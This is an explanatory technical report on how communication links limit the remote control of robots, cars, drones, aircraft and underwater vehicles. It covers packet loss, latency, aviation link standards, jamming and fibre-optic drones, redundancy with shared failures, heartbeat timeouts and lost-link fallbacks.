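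When reports are lost in bursts, whether the variance stays bounded depends on how quickly the link recovers. Let r be the probability that a failed link delivers the next report. Each further step of the outage multiplies the variance by a² and occurs with probability 1 − r, so the variance stays bounded only if a²(1 − r) is less than 1. Suppose a link delivers 80 per cent of its reports, but its outages last five reports on average, which means r = 0.2. For a = 1.2 the product is 1.44 × 0.8, or about 1.15, and the variance has no limit. With independent losses, the same 80 per cent would give a variance of only 1.4q, so the average loss rate alone cannot show whether a link is safe.

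### The data-rate theorem

A link must also carry enough information. Under the data-rate theorem, a controller can stabilise a one-variable system with a greater than 1 only if the link carries more than log₂ a bits per step on average. Each step multiplies the range in which the true value might lie by a, and each bit can halve that range, so the bits must shrink the range faster than the system expands it. For a = 1.2, the minimum is about 0.26 bits per step, or roughly one bit every four steps. A system with several unstable variables needs the sum of their individual minimums. These rates are far lower than a video link's, so a remote operator is more often limited by the data rate needed for a usable picture.

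### Feeling through a link that loses half its messages

In some applications, people hardly notice that half the messages are missing. *The human touch for teleoperation* (Kroep, 2025) examines systems that let an operator feel what a remote robot touches. A 2014 proposal for such applications, the "Tactile Internet", called for a round-trip delay of one millisecond and a reliability of 99.99999 per cent. Kroep's results suggest that the reliability figure is much stricter than necessary for the signals he tested.

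In the first experiment, 13 people aged 20 to 64 held a desktop device that recorded their hand's position and pushed back against their hand. They used it to push a virtual slider left and right to follow a moving target. The device sent 1,000 position updates a second over a network whose delay and loss Kroep could set. Each trial lasted 20 seconds, the settings came in random order, and participants graded the experience from 1 to 10.

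With no added delay, a random loss of 20 per cent made no significant difference to the grades, and even 50 per cent was barely noticeable. A hand moves very little in a millisecond, so the next update almost replaces the missing one. The receiver also filled gaps by assuming that the hand continued at its last reported speed, which each message included. Kroep calculated the average time since the last update, which equals the age of information without the network delay:

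| Share of updates lost | Random losses | Losses in bursts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.75 ms | 1.5 ms |
| 50% | 1.5 ms | 4.5 ms |
| 80% | 4.5 ms | 16.5 ms |

The signal's average age doesn't fully explain the grades. A random loss of 80 per cent made the signal about as late as a four-millisecond delay did, but participants graded the loss much lower. Under a constant delay the robot still follows the hand's true path, only slightly later, whereas under heavy losses it follows a guess during each gap, which is wrong when the hand changes direction.

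Tolerance for losses also depended on how many spare updates the signal contained. In some trials, Kroep used a compression method that sends an update only when the change is large enough to feel. Compression alone hardly affected the experience. Without it, participants barely noticed a 50 per cent loss, but with it they noticed when the network lost 20 to 25 per cent of the remaining updates, because compression had already removed the ones nobody would miss.

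In the second experiment, 17 people tapped virtual surfaces of different stiffness and pushed a cube through a narrow gate. A loss of 50 per cent made a significant difference only for stiff surfaces, and bursts of losses were again worse than random losses. The system calculated the force by multiplying the stiffness by how far the hand had sunk into the surface. An error of one millimetre in that depth changes the force by 0.14 newtons on the softest surface, which is hard to feel, and by 3.9 newtons on the stiffest, roughly the weight of a 400-gram object.

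These experiments don't show that every control link can lose half its messages without harm. If a command sent only once is lost, no later message replaces it. Compressed video tolerates far less loss (Kroep gives a limit of about 2 per cent), and the experiments avoided this problem by redrawing the scene from position data instead of sending video. The groups were also small, and participants rated how the interaction felt. A loss that 13 people don't notice might still make their movements less accurate.

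### When operators see different pictures

An operator who supervises partly independent robots can manage with far fewer updates, because the robots do the detailed work themselves. *On Multi-Human Multi-Robot Remote Interaction* (Patel, Sonar and Pinciroli, 2021) tested how long the gaps between updates could be. Twenty students used a web browser to choose an object and its destination, and simulated robots arranged themselves around the object and pushed it there. Each student did the task six times, with 0 to 2.5 seconds between screen updates.

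Longer gaps made the task slower and more tiring. The students didn't give significantly more or fewer commands, but they waited longer between them, much like the operators who moved and waited under a constant delay. One student in ten gave up at the longest gaps. Eleven said they had reached the limit of their frustration at 2.5 seconds but carried on, and seven thought they could have handled longer gaps.

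Next, the same people worked in ten pairs. Each person's screen updated every 0.25 or every 2.25 seconds, and each pair tried all four combinations. If latency is negligible, the average age of the picture is half the interval, so it was about 0.13 seconds with the short interval and 1.13 seconds with the long one. Pairs finished fastest when both people had the short interval, slowest when both had the long one, and in between when the intervals differed.

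When one partner had a fast screen and the other a slow one, the two differed significantly in reported effort, trust in the system and understanding of what the robots were doing. A single average for the team would hide these differences. By average rank, people with the slow screen understood the robots less when their partner had a fast screen than when both screens were slow. This is probably because the partner with the fast screen gives more orders between updates to the slow screen, so the other person finds the robots in unexpected places. Both partners understood each other's intentions about equally well, perhaps because Patel and colleagues didn't disturb the connection between them.

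Ten participants preferred to have the fast screen, even if their partner got the slow one. Five preferred to take the slow screen to spare their partner, and four preferred equal conditions even if both screens were slow. One liked the slow screen because it left more time to think. These proportions are rough because there were only ten pairs of students, but someone who assigns operators to links of different quality should probably ask them first. The updates came at regular intervals, so people could learn when to expect the next picture. Random gaps of the same average length might be harder to handle.

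### Interrupted commands in a simulated aircraft

A fast aircraft has much less time to wait when it stops receiving commands. Pang and colleagues simulated an F-16 fighter whose commands came over an unreliable link. No human pilot took part; an autopilot calculated the commands, and the simulation delayed and interrupted them at random. During an outage, the simulation set the turning and climbing commands to neutral so that the aircraft would return to straight and level flight.

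The aircraft had to fly past a series of points in order. The easier route had three points, and the harder one had four and required the tightest turn the aircraft could make. The researchers varied the one-way latency from 0 to 0.1 seconds and the availability of the link from 50 to 100 per cent, and ran each route about 1.1 million times. The success rate fell as latency rose or availability dropped, slowly at first and then sharply. The harder route needed a better link to reach the same success rate.

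On the harder route, a longer delay sometimes worked better. With a link that never failed, the aircraft completed the route at latencies of 0.062 and 0.064 seconds, but at 0.063 it circled the last point without ever reaching it. The autopilot kept trying to reach the point with its tightest turn, whereas at the other two latencies it flew further away and approached again. The exact values depend on this aircraft, autopilot and route, but a designer can't assume that a system that works at its longest expected delay will work at all shorter ones.

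This result also shows that communicability, the researchers' combined measure of latency, availability and continuity, hardly changes with delays that matter greatly in flight. Their simulated message was 448 bits long and took about 0.19 seconds to send at 2,400 bits per second. At 95 per cent availability, their formula gives 0.941 without latency and 0.936 with a latency of 0.1 seconds. At full availability, it gives exactly 1 at any latency, including the one at which the aircraft circled forever. Pang and colleagues therefore plot success separately for each range of latency. Engineers can use communicability to help estimate whether a message will get through, but they need the flight simulation to learn whether the aircraft can be controlled.

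The simulation also covered only one family of outages, in which the failure and recovery rates always added up to one. With time in seconds, a link with 95 per cent availability therefore worked for 20 seconds on average and then failed for about one. The aircraft flew at about 165 metres per second, so it travelled about 165 metres without commands during an average outage. A link that fails for one minute in every twenty has the same availability, but the aircraft would fly about ten kilometres during each outage.

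Air traffic control is more tolerant of lost and delayed messages because its instructions are less frequent. Pang and colleagues describe a simulation by Bulusu and co-workers in which remotely piloted aircraft merged with other arriving traffic. Aircraft were more likely to come too close to each other when more than 20% of control messages were lost, or when an aircraft took longer than 30 seconds to respond.

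### The two generals problem

An operator who sends an important command wants to know that it arrived. The machine can send an acknowledgement, but the acknowledgement can also be lost.

Computer scientists illustrate the difficulty with two generals camped on opposite sides of an enemy valley. They will win only if they attack together, and either army will lose if it attacks alone. They can communicate only by messenger, and the enemy may capture the messenger. The first general proposes to attack at dawn, but won't attack unless he knows that the second has received the message. The second sends a confirmation, but can't know whether it arrived. If the first then confirms that he received the confirmation, he can't know whether his reply arrived either.

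No finite number of messages can guarantee that the two generals attack together if any message might be lost. Suppose some plan could, and take the one with the fewest messages. The sender of the last message can't know whether it arrived, so the sender attacks either way. The plan must work even if that message is lost, so the recipient must also attack without it. The last message is therefore unnecessary, and a shorter plan would work, which is a contradiction. A plan with no messages fails too, because the generals would have no way to agree on a time.

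Acknowledgements are still useful, because an operator who receives one knows that the command arrived. But when none comes, the operator can't tell whether the command or the acknowledgement was lost. Suppose each direction of the link independently loses 10 per cent of its messages. Out of 100 commands, on average, 81 arrive and their acknowledgements get back, 10 are lost, and 9 arrive but their acknowledgements are lost. When there is no acknowledgement, the robot is therefore almost as likely to be carrying out the order as not.

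Repeating a command raises the chance that it arrives, but the repetition must be harmless if the first one got through. "Stop" is safe to send twice, but sending "move forward one metre" twice might move a robot two metres. Designers can number the commands so that the robot ignores duplicates, or have each command state the destination instead of the distance.

Neither side can be certain through messages alone, so both need a rule for what to do when messages stop, and this rule can be a time limit. Suppose a robot stops whenever it has received nothing for one second. If the operator stops transmitting, the robot will stop shortly afterwards, and the operator can count on this without an acknowledgement, provided the robot's clock and brakes work. The drawback is that an outage of just over a second also stops a robot that was operating properly. The time limit should therefore be longer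 than the harmless gaps on that link but short enough to prevent an accident. The designer can't determine this limit from an average loss rate.

### How aviation specifies link performance

Aviation authorities already include a time limit in their communication requirements. ICAO's Required Communication Performance, which applies to crewed aircraft, sets values for the availability, continuity, integrity and transaction time of an exchange, such as an instruction and the pilot's reply. Pang and colleagues describe the transaction time as the longest the exchange may take before the people involved switch to another procedure. Continuity and integrity both depend on this limit, so a reply that arrives too late counts as a failure, just like one that never arrives. The standard defines five classes, each named after its transaction time in seconds.

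| Class | Typical use |
|---|---|
| RCP10 | A controller intervenes by voice to keep aircraft 5 nautical miles apart |
| RCP60 | Text messages that supplement the voice link |
| RCP120 and RCP240 | A controller intervenes where aircraft are 15 or 30 nautical miles apart |
| RCP400 | Satellite or long-range radio where aircraft are even further apart |

The permitted time is longer when aircraft are farther apart, because there is more time to prevent a collision. An authority can require a class for a particular area and approve any equipment that meets it, so airlines don't have to install a specific radio. In 2017, for example, the American aviation authority and the airline JetBlue tested a satellite voice system and found that it met the requirements of RCP400.

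For remotely piloted aircraft, a group of aviation authorities called JARUS proposed a similar standard, Required C2 Link Performance. It applies the same four parameters to the whole command and control link, which matters because a good radio doesn't help if the ground network behind it fails. Latency and availability don't measure how often the link interrupts an exchange, though some researchers consider them sufficient to evaluate it.

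A requirement that sounds strict for one exchange may be weak for a whole flight. If continuity is 99.9 per cent and a flight involves 100 independent exchanges, the chance that all of them finish in time is 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90 per cent, so roughly one flight in ten will have at least one exchange that fails. The authority can accept this if the crew has a safe procedure for a missing reply. If a single missing reply could cause a collision, continuity would have to be much higher.

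## How distance, water, terrain and jamming limit links

A link's surroundings determine its shortest possible delay, how much data it can carry and how often it breaks. Signals can't travel faster than light, and hills can block them. An aviation authority can require a reply within ten seconds, but it can't remove these physical limits.

### Distance

Radio waves and light travel at about 300,000 kilometres a second in space, and light in a glass fibre travels at about 200,000. The table shows the shortest possible delays, and all equipment adds to them.

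| Path | Length | One way | Round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Glass fibre between two cities | 1,000 km | 5 ms | 10 ms |
| Low-orbit satellite directly overhead | 550 km up, 550 km down | 4 ms | 7 ms |
| Geostationary satellite | 36,000 km up, 36,000 km down | 0.24 s | 0.48 s |
| Earth to the Moon | 384,000 km | 1.3 s | 2.6 s |
| Earth to Mars, closest | 55 million km | 3 min | 6 min |
| Earth to Mars, farthest | 400 million km | 22 min | 44 min |

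A geostationary satellite circles above the equator once a day, so it stays at the same point in the sky and a fixed dish can point at it. This requires an altitude of 36,000 kilometres. A command travels that distance up and again down, and the video makes the same trip back, for a total delay of nearly half a second. This delay cuts the crossover limit to about a third of what it is for a driver in the car. That is enough to give a drone a new heading while its autopilot keeps it level, but probably too little to land it by hand in gusty wind. Low-orbit satellites add hardly any delay, but each one crosses the sky in minutes, so the link has to switch from one satellite to the next.

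A signal also spreads out as it travels, so its strength falls with the square of the distance. Mars is about seven times farther from Earth at its farthest than at its closest, so at its farthest the same transmitter delivers only about a fiftieth of the signal, and the link has to carry fewer bits per second. Planets also block the path as they rotate, and the Sun disrupts it when Mars passes behind the Sun. Engineers can calculate these outages years ahead, so operators can prepare the machine for them. They can't do this for unpredictable outages, such as when a truck parks in front of an antenna.

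An operator on Earth can still control a robotic arm on the Moon by making one movement at a time and waiting to see its result. With Mars, each wait would last 6 to 44 minutes, so rover operators send instructions for a long stretch of work instead of single movements.

### Water

Seawater conducts electricity because it contains dissolved salt. A radio wave drives electric currents in the water, and these currents turn the wave's energy into heat. Engineers describe the loss by the skin depth δ, the distance over which the wave's amplitude falls to 37 per cent:

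δ = 1 / √(π f μ σ).

Here f is the frequency, σ is the conductivity of the water and μ is a magnetic constant, 4π × 10⁻⁷ in standard units. Omeke, Abubakar and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning for the Internet of Underwater Things*, give 4 siemens per metre as a typical conductivity. At that conductivity, a one-megahertz wave, in the AM radio range, has a skin depth of 25 centimetres. Ten metres of water is 40 skin depths, which leaves a few billionths of a billionth of the amplitude. At ten kilohertz the skin depth is 2.5 metres and about 2 per cent of the amplitude is left after ten metres, but a wave of such low frequency can carry little data.

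Radio waves of 3 to 30 hertz can travel thousands of kilometres above the sea surface, but they penetrate a few hundred metres of seawater at most. They also need enormous antennas and carry only bits per minute. Omeke and colleagues write that these waves can travel thousands of kilometres through seawater, but their own conductivity figure implies a skin depth of only about 145 metres even at 3 hertz.

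Light can carry far more data. In ideal conditions, underwater optical links reach more than a gigabit per second over 100 metres. In typical ocean water the range is 10 to 20 metres, and in murky coastal water it can shrink to centimetres. The transmitter and receiver also have to point at each other while currents move them. *A Survey on Sensor-based Planning and Control for Unmanned Underwater Vehicles* (Vishwakarma, Bedmutha and colleagues, 2026) considers such links suitable for short bursts of data, for example when a vehicle returns to its dock. Another short-range method uses the magnetic field between two coils. *MI-ISAC* (2026) recommends it for groups of vehicles that swim close together, because it adds practically no delay. But the signal falls with the cube of the distance, so doubling the distance cuts it to an eighth.

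For longer distances, engineers use sound, which seawater absorbs much less. Higher frequencies carry more data but fade faster, so designers have to trade data rate for range. According to *State-of-the-Art Underwater Vehicles and Technologies Enabling Smart Ocean* (2024), frequencies of 1 to 10 kilohertz reach tens or even hundreds of kilometres, 10 to 100 kilohertz reach a few kilometres, and higher frequencies reach only tens of metres. *Hierarchical Edge Computing in SAGSIN* (2026) gives a typical data rate of 1 to 10 kilobits per second and a power requirement of tens of watts for a link of several kilometres, which is a heavy load for a small battery.

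Sound is also slow. It travels through water at about 1,500 metres per second, so with a vehicle 3 kilometres away

one way = 3,000 / 1,500 = 2 s, and round trip = 4 s.

The four-second round trip is longer than a radio signal takes to reach the Moon and return. A vehicle moving at 1.5 metres per second covers six metres in that time. If the operator's "stop" command is lost, a system that waits for a missing acknowledgement before resending will send it again at least four seconds later. At 5 kilobits per second, a 50-kilobyte photograph takes 80 seconds to send, and one second of video from a typical car camera (8 megabits) would take about 27 minutes.

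The delay also varies because the speed of sound depends on temperature, salinity and pressure, and differences between layers of water bend the sound's path. In shallow water, echoes from the surface and the seabed can arrive more than 100 milliseconds after the direct sound and overlap the next part of the message. Ships, waves and snapping shrimp add noise.

Slow acoustic links leave the operator of a fleet of small underwater research vehicles at Brigham Young University with little information or control. *Low-cost Multi-agent Fleet for Acoustic Cooperative Localization Research* (Durrant, Meyers and colleagues, 2025) describes the vehicles, which cost less than $3,000 each to build and carry acoustic modems that send 30 bytes every four seconds. A lead vehicle asks the others for their status one at a time, since simultaneous messages would collide. Each 28-byte reply contains the vehicle's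 position, depth and a few status flags. If each turn takes four seconds, the operator hears from each vehicle every eight seconds with two vehicles reporting, and every twenty seconds with five. The operator can watch these reports on a screen but, for now, can send only one command, which aborts the mission. Durrant and colleagues describe this as keeping a human in the loop, but "on the loop" is more accurate because the operator approves nothing and can only abort.

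Many underwater vehicles trail a cable that gives the operator live video but also pulls on the vehicle and limits where it can go. Vishwakarma and colleagues conclude that a submerged vehicle without a cable has to make its own steering decisions.

### Buildings, handovers and crowded cells

On land, most remotely supervised vehicles use the mobile phone network. Its engineers name the two directions from the phone's point of view, so their "uplink" carries the vehicle's video and their "downlink" carries the operator's commands. This report uses the two terms the other way around.

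Sending video from a vehicle is harder than sending commands to it because mobile carriers built their networks for people who download more than they upload. In *Teleoperating Autonomous Vehicles over Commercial 5G Networks*, Fezeu, Carpenter and colleagues (2025) measured average speeds on T-Mobile's network in Minneapolis of 527 megabits per second to the car and 78 from it. One camera needs 8 megabits per second. A lidar, a sensor that measures distances with laser light, needs 277, and its data took a median of about six seconds to arrive. Commands, which are much smaller, took a median of 17 milliseconds, although more than a third missed the industry's target of 20.

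The researchers drove about 70 laps of three city routes over six months, recording the radio signal and the delay of each video frame. Their data show how three common problems affect the operator.

**Shadowing** occurs when a building, hill or large vehicle in a signal's path weakens it. The network then sends fewer bits at a time and resends those that arrive damaged, so video queues in the car. With three cameras running, the average frame delay was 400 milliseconds with a good signal and 770 with a poor one.

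In a **handover**, the car's connection moves from one cell (the area that one antenna serves) to another, usually because the new antenna's signal has become stronger. Frame delay rose from just under 50 milliseconds to 89 during a handover, then settled at 42, lower than before. On turns, the network sometimes moved the car to a new cell and back within 15 seconds. Several handovers in quick succession did much more harm than a single one. In the worst stretches, frame delay rose from 0.1 to 4 seconds and could stay high for more than half a minute.

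**Congestion** occurs when users want more capacity than a cell has. When two vehicles streamed lidar data at once, each got about half the capacity and the median delay more than doubled. Software can reduce the video quality when the link slows down, but it first has to detect the slowdown. In one test, the radio capacity fell within milliseconds, but the video software took about ten seconds to lower its data rate. Until then it kept adding frames to a growing queue, so the operator saw increasingly delayed video.

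When Fezeu and colleagues streamed the front camera's raw feed, the median network delay was 73.5 milliseconds, but 8.7 per cent of frames took more than half a second. With better compression, using the H.265 format, only about 0.5 per cent of frames missed the target of 100 milliseconds from camera to decoded picture. That is still about 18 seconds of video per hour. If the late frames were evenly spread, the operator would hardly notice one every seven seconds at 30 frames a second, but they tend to cluster at a corner with poor reception or during a handover.

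### Field tests in Modena and Luxembourg

A second radio system can fill some of the gaps. Cauchi, Solida and colleagues (2026), in *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis*, drove laps of a test district in Modena, Italy, at an average of 30 km/h. Their car sent every video packet simultaneously over 5G and ITS-G5, a short-range radio that connects cars to roadside units. ITS-G5 delivered the packet first in 96.7 per cent of cases. Its typical latency was 2 to 3 milliseconds, compared with 18 to 20 for 5G. It worked almost perfectly within sight of a roadside unit but dropped out abruptly elsewhere, while 5G covered the whole route with varying quality.

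These typical values reveal little about the worst delays. Packet loss is the clearest evidence of poor link performance in Modena. 5G delivered nearly all packets on most of the route, but only about 90 per cent at some complex junctions and in streets between tall buildings, because of shadowing and competition from other users. That loss of about 10 per cent is five times what Kroep considered tolerable for compressed video. On some southern stretches the signal fell below the threshold for recording data, so the statistics may omit the worst places.

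Cauchi and colleagues calculate a total delay of 162 to 178 milliseconds by adding network latency to the 150 to 160 milliseconds their system needs from camera to screen. They consider this safe for remote driving, although their introduction gives a target of 100 to 150 milliseconds. They measured the camera-to-screen time in a laboratory, with a different video format from the one used on the road. The total also leaves out the time taken by the operator's command and the car's response.

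That response can take longer than everything else. In a car park in Luxembourg, Provost, Hawlader and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Latency Measurement Methodology for Connected and Autonomous Vehicle Teleoperation*, attached motion sensors to the operator's steering wheel and the car's. They also placed a small lamp in front of the car's camera and a light sensor on the operator's screen. The median delay for the whole loop was 498 milliseconds on 5G and 516 on 4G. The 5G average breaks down roughly as follows:

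| Part of the loop | Delay |
|---|---|
| Car's steering system | 270 ms |
| Camera | 120 ms |
| Video processing and screen | 58 ms |
| Network, both directions | 25 ms |
| Steering input and command processing | 25 ms |

The researchers estimated the first two values by subtracting the measured parts from the total, so those values are less certain than the rest. Even so, a perfect network would have saved only about 25 of the 500 milliseconds. *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (Testouri, Elghazaly and colleagues, 2025), which describes an earlier test by the same group, reports a similar camera-to-screen delay of 202 milliseconds and a network round trip of 47 milliseconds. In the 2026 test, however, the car stood still, so it made no handovers and passed no buildings. The result therefore describes a good connection and doesn't cover the moments of poor connection that the Minneapolis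 team recorded.

### Is the network still the main problem?

In their review *Teleoperation Bottlenecks*, Balint Varga of the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology (KIT) and Tamás Haidegger of Óbuda University argue that once a network is good enough, better screens and training should achieve more than making it faster. They compare published requirements with what 5G can deliver. Remote surgery should ideally have a total delay below 200 milliseconds, care robots can manage with 500, and remote driving needs video within 100 milliseconds and commands within 20. They conclude that 5G can meet the needs of most applications "under favorable conditions". Once the network meets those needs, the operator's skill, workload and understanding of the scene limit performance.

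The crossover model supports part of this argument. At the Luxembourg delay of half a second, removing all the network delay would raise the limit only from about 2.1 to 2.2 radians per second. Halving the steering system's delay would raise it to about 2.6, so hardware deserves attention as well as people.

The review's own experiment is weaker evidence. Five people used a surgical robot to guide a loop along a bent wire, over a connection with a round-trip delay below 20 milliseconds. Their results varied strongly with experience, and force feedback helped the experienced operators but gave the novices more to think about. People's results therefore differ even on an excellent link, but the experiment didn't include a bad link, so it can't show that people matter more than the link.

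The conclusion also depends on the favourable conditions. The review's table lists the few messages that arrive very late as a bottleneck for remote driving, alongside the operator's situational awareness. For a care robot that can stop and wait, a four-second delay once an hour is a nuisance, and designers can reasonably concentrate on the screen and the training. A remotely driven car at 50 km/h travels 56 metres during the same delay, and operator training can't shorten that distance.

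### Jamming and fibre-optic drones

An enemy can deliberately jam a link by transmitting noise on its frequency. A receiver can decode a message only if the signal is strong enough compared with that noise. A jammer close to the receiver needs little power because signal strength falls with the square of the distance. If the operator is ten kilometres from a drone, the jammer is one kilometre away and both transmit with equal power, the jammer's signal is a hundred times stronger at the drone. As the drone approaches a jammer near its target, the operator's signal weakens and the noise grows.

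The small attack drones in Ukraine need radio both to receive commands and to send back video. Volný's *Nejmodernější rušičky za miliony jsou k ničemu*, a Czech news article, gives common frequencies of 868 megahertz, 915 megahertz and 2.4 gigahertz for commands and 5.8 gigahertz for video. The last tens of metres were the hardest, because terrain and jammers on the ground cut off the video when the drone flew low, and the pilot had to steer almost blind. The article puts the hit rate below 20 per cent in many operations, but doesn't establish how many of the misses were due to jamming.

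Russia and Ukraine have both responded to jamming by flying drones controlled through a cable. The drone carries a spool of optical fibre thinner than fishing line and unwinds it in flight. Commands and video travel as light inside the glass, where a radio jammer can't reach them, and the drone emits no radio signal that could reveal its position or the pilot's. The delay is negligible, about 0.2 milliseconds for 40 kilometres of fibre. Russia first used these drones on a large scale in the Kursk region in August 2024, according to the Atlantic Council's *Fiber-optic drones have emerged as critical kit for both Russia and Ukraine*, and Ukraine had more than 80 designs of its own within months of starting to copy them in 2025. Vivdych (2026) reported in *20% to 70%* that they now make up 70 per cent of the drones that Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth.

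The cable's spool adds weight, so the drone flies more slowly and carries less. Some models with 40 kilometres of fibre can lift only fairly light loads, according to El HuffPost's *Los expertos militares ucranianos coinciden*. The length of the fibre also sets a fixed limit on range. Ukraine's defence minister, Mykhailo Fedorov, has said that in late 2025 Russia began deploying versions with a range of up to 50 kilometres.

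A jammed radio link can recover when the drone leaves the jammer's range, but a cut fibre-optic cable cannot, so its recovery rate in the on-off model of Pang and colleagues is zero. Forsal.pl's *Ukraina wdraża wieżyczkę AI do zestrzeliwania dronów na włóknie optycznym* lists cutting the cable as one of the few reliable defences, along with attacking the operator. Fibre therefore works best for a short, one-way flight. A delivery robot going back and forth through traffic all day would soon have its cable run over. Drones that cannot use a cable can use onboard guidance for the final approach, when the radio link is most likely to fail.

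### When one event causes the need and cuts the link

Reliability figures usually describe an average day, but people need to intervene most on unusual days. A wildfire can block the roads and burn the power lines that supply the phone masts. Attackers jam the area where a drone is about to strike. Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) reported that traffic signals and mobile networks failed together during the San Francisco blackout of December 2025. On a smaller scale, 5G in Modena lost packets at complex junctions, where an automated car is more likely to need advice than on a straight road.

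Suppose a company's delivery robots ask for help 1,000 times a year, including ten times during blackouts. The link fails for 1 per cent of requests on ordinary days and for eight of the ten made during blackouts. About 18 requests fail in total, so the company can truthfully report a success rate of 98 per cent, even though most requests made during blackouts fail.

The obvious remedy is a second link, but its value depends on what the two links share. Say that each link is down 1 per cent of the time, or about 88 hours a year. If they fail independently, both are down for

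0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001

of the time, which is about 53 minutes a year.

Now suppose that the two links belong to different phone companies, but both companies have their antennas on the same mast with the same power supply. The mast loses power 0.5 per cent of the time, and each company's own equipment fails independently about 0.5 per cent of the time. Each link is still down about 1 per cent of the time, so neither looks worse than before. Both are down whenever the mast has no power, or when it has power and both companies' equipment fails:

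0.005 + 0.995 × 0.005 × 0.005 ≈ 0.005.

| Number of links | Time without any link per year, if independent | Same, with a shared mast |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88 hours | 88 hours |
| 2 | 53 minutes | 44 hours |
| 3 | 32 seconds | 44 hours |

The second link halves the outage rather than dividing it by a hundred, and the third barely reduces it further. Adding more links on that mast cannot bring the total below the 44 hours when the power is off, so a battery for the mast would help more than a third phone contract. If the same blackout cuts power to the mast and leaves the robots stranded at dark traffic lights, the backup link will fail during the hours the company bought it to cover.

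Parts shared by two links are easy to overlook because they may be far from the antenna. The 4G and 5G services that Provost's team compared in Luxembourg ran through the same core network, so a fault there could disable both. In Modena, the roadside radio and 5G used different antennas, but both ran from the same computer in the car to the same city network. In Minneapolis, switching between two phone companies kept the video delay below 100 milliseconds most of the time, which shows that a second company can help with weak signals and handovers, but not what happens when the whole district loses power. A company that runs robots can learn how a shared failure would affect them by tracing both links from the robot to the operator's desk, including their power supplies, and then switching off each shared part in a test.

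## What the machine does when the link is lost

Backup links make outages rarer but can't prevent all of them. The designers of every remotely supervised machine therefore have to decide how long it waits before treating the link as lost, what it does then, and how a human takes over again when the link recovers.

### Detecting a lost link

The control station sends the machine a short message, called a heartbeat, at regular intervals, even when there is no command to send. Without heartbeats, the machine couldn't distinguish a lost link from a satisfied operator who sends nothing for an hour. Software on the machine declares the link lost when a set number of heartbeats in a row fail to arrive. The station checks for missing reports from the machine in the same way.

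These two checks can give different results. If only the downlink fails, the operator's picture freezes, but the machine still receives every heartbeat and carries on unwatched. To detect this, each heartbeat can include the number of the latest report the station received. When that number stops rising, the machine's software can infer that its reports aren't getting through. The American aviation authority, the FAA, counts a failure in either direction as a lost link (Thompson, Sollenberger and colleagues, 2020, *Validation of Unmanned Aircraft Systems Contingency Procedures and Requirements*).

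If a separate program or a network device generates the heartbeat, the heartbeat may continue after the program that sends the commands has crashed. The machine then keeps going even though nobody can control it.

A short time limit detects a real loss quickly but causes more false alarms. Suppose the station sends ten heartbeats a second, and the link loses each one with probability p = 0.1, independently of the others. Let E_k be the average number of heartbeats until k of them in a row are missing. The count first has to reach k − 1, which takes E_(k−1) heartbeats on average, and then one more heartbeat is due. With probability p it is also missing, and the count is complete. Otherwise the count starts again from zero. This gives

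E_k = E_(k−1) + 1 + (1 − p) · E_k, and therefore E_k = (E_(k−1) + 1) / p.

Starting from E_0 = 0, the results are 10, 110, 1,110 and so on. At ten heartbeats a second, they correspond to these times:

| Misses in a row before the alarm | Time to detect a real loss | Average time between false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 s | 1 second |
| 2 | 0.2 s | 11 seconds |
| 3 | 0.3 s | about 2 minutes |
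| 4 | 0.4 s | 19 minutes |
| 5 | 0.5 s | 3 hours |
| 6 | 0.6 s | 31 hours |

Waiting for one more miss takes another tenth of a second and makes false alarms about ten times rarer. At 50 km/h, a car travels about one car length farther if its software waits for six misses instead of three. This is probably worthwhile for a single car, but a company with 1,000 cars on the road would still have a false alarm somewhere in its fleet about every two minutes.

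These figures are too optimistic if losses come in bursts. Suppose the link still loses 10 per cent of its heartbeats, but after each missing heartbeat the next is also missing half the time. Bursts then average two misses, and a new one begins about every 20 heartbeats, or two seconds. One burst in four lasts at least three misses, so a three-miss rule gives a false alarm about every 8 seconds. One in 32 lasts at least six, so the six-miss rule gives a false alarm about every minute instead of every 31 hours. To make false alarms as rare as before, the designer would have to wait for 17 misses, which takes 1.7 seconds. A car at 50 km/h travels 24 metres in that time.

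An engineer therefore needs to measure how long the gaps last on the routes where the machine will work. Even then, any time limit is a guess about whether the link is about to recover. Designers can reduce the harm from a wrong guess by setting several limits, each triggering a stronger response. A remotely driven car might ease off the accelerator after 0.3 seconds, because slowing slightly for a false alarm hardly matters, but wait two seconds before starting to pull over.

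### Choosing a fallback

Once the machine declares the link lost, it carries out a fallback chosen in advance. Each common fallback depends on assumptions that can be false.

| Fallback | What it assumes | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position (hover, circle or wait) | The link will soon recover, and there is enough energy to wait | The outage is long, the battery is low or other traffic needs the space |
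| Stop | The machine can stand still safely, and others can see and avoid it | It is in a live traffic lane, on a level crossing or in the way of a fire engine |
| Return | The machine can find its way, the route is clear and there is enough energy | Jamming affects navigation too, a hill is in the way or an enemy could follow it to its operator |
| Land | The ground below is free | It is above a crowd, a road or water |
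| Continue the mission | The plan is still valid, and no remaining step needs approval | Conditions have changed, or the operator was trying to stop the machine |

The energy needed for the return flight is easy to underestimate. Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second through the air and has a tailwind of 5 metres per second on the way out. It covers 3 kilometres in two and a half minutes. On the way back, the same wind slows it to 10 metres per second over the ground, and the flight takes five minutes. If its software had reserved only as much energy for the return as the outward flight used, the battery would run out 1.5 kilometres from home.

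The machine has to rely on information it received before the link failed. A drone that took off from a ship may return to where the ship was an hour ago. If a crane went up after the operator planned the return route, the drone may fly into the crane. Operators can reduce these risks by updating the fallback plan during the mission, while the link still works.

Designers often combine several fallbacks. A small drone might hover for 20 seconds in case the link recovers, then fly home, and land early if the battery runs low. The best choice can also change during a trip. A delivery robot on a pavement can stop and wait, but one halfway across a road should usually finish crossing. An aeroplane can't stop in mid-air, and shortly before landing it may be safer to land than to turn away.

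A Mars rover normally continues its mission when it loses contact. Stopping at every gap would waste most of the mission, and there is no traffic for the rover to block. Continuing would be reckless for a machine whose next step requires a human's approval, because the approval can't arrive while the link is down.

### Lost-link drones and air traffic control

A machine's fallback also affects people who have no link to it. Air traffic controllers keep aircraft apart by giving them instructions, but a drone that has lost its link can't follow them. Controllers have to move other aircraft out of its way, so they need to know where it will go. On some drones, the transponder (the radio device that identifies an aircraft on controllers' screens) automatically switches to the code 7400, which means "lost link" but doesn't include the drone's route.

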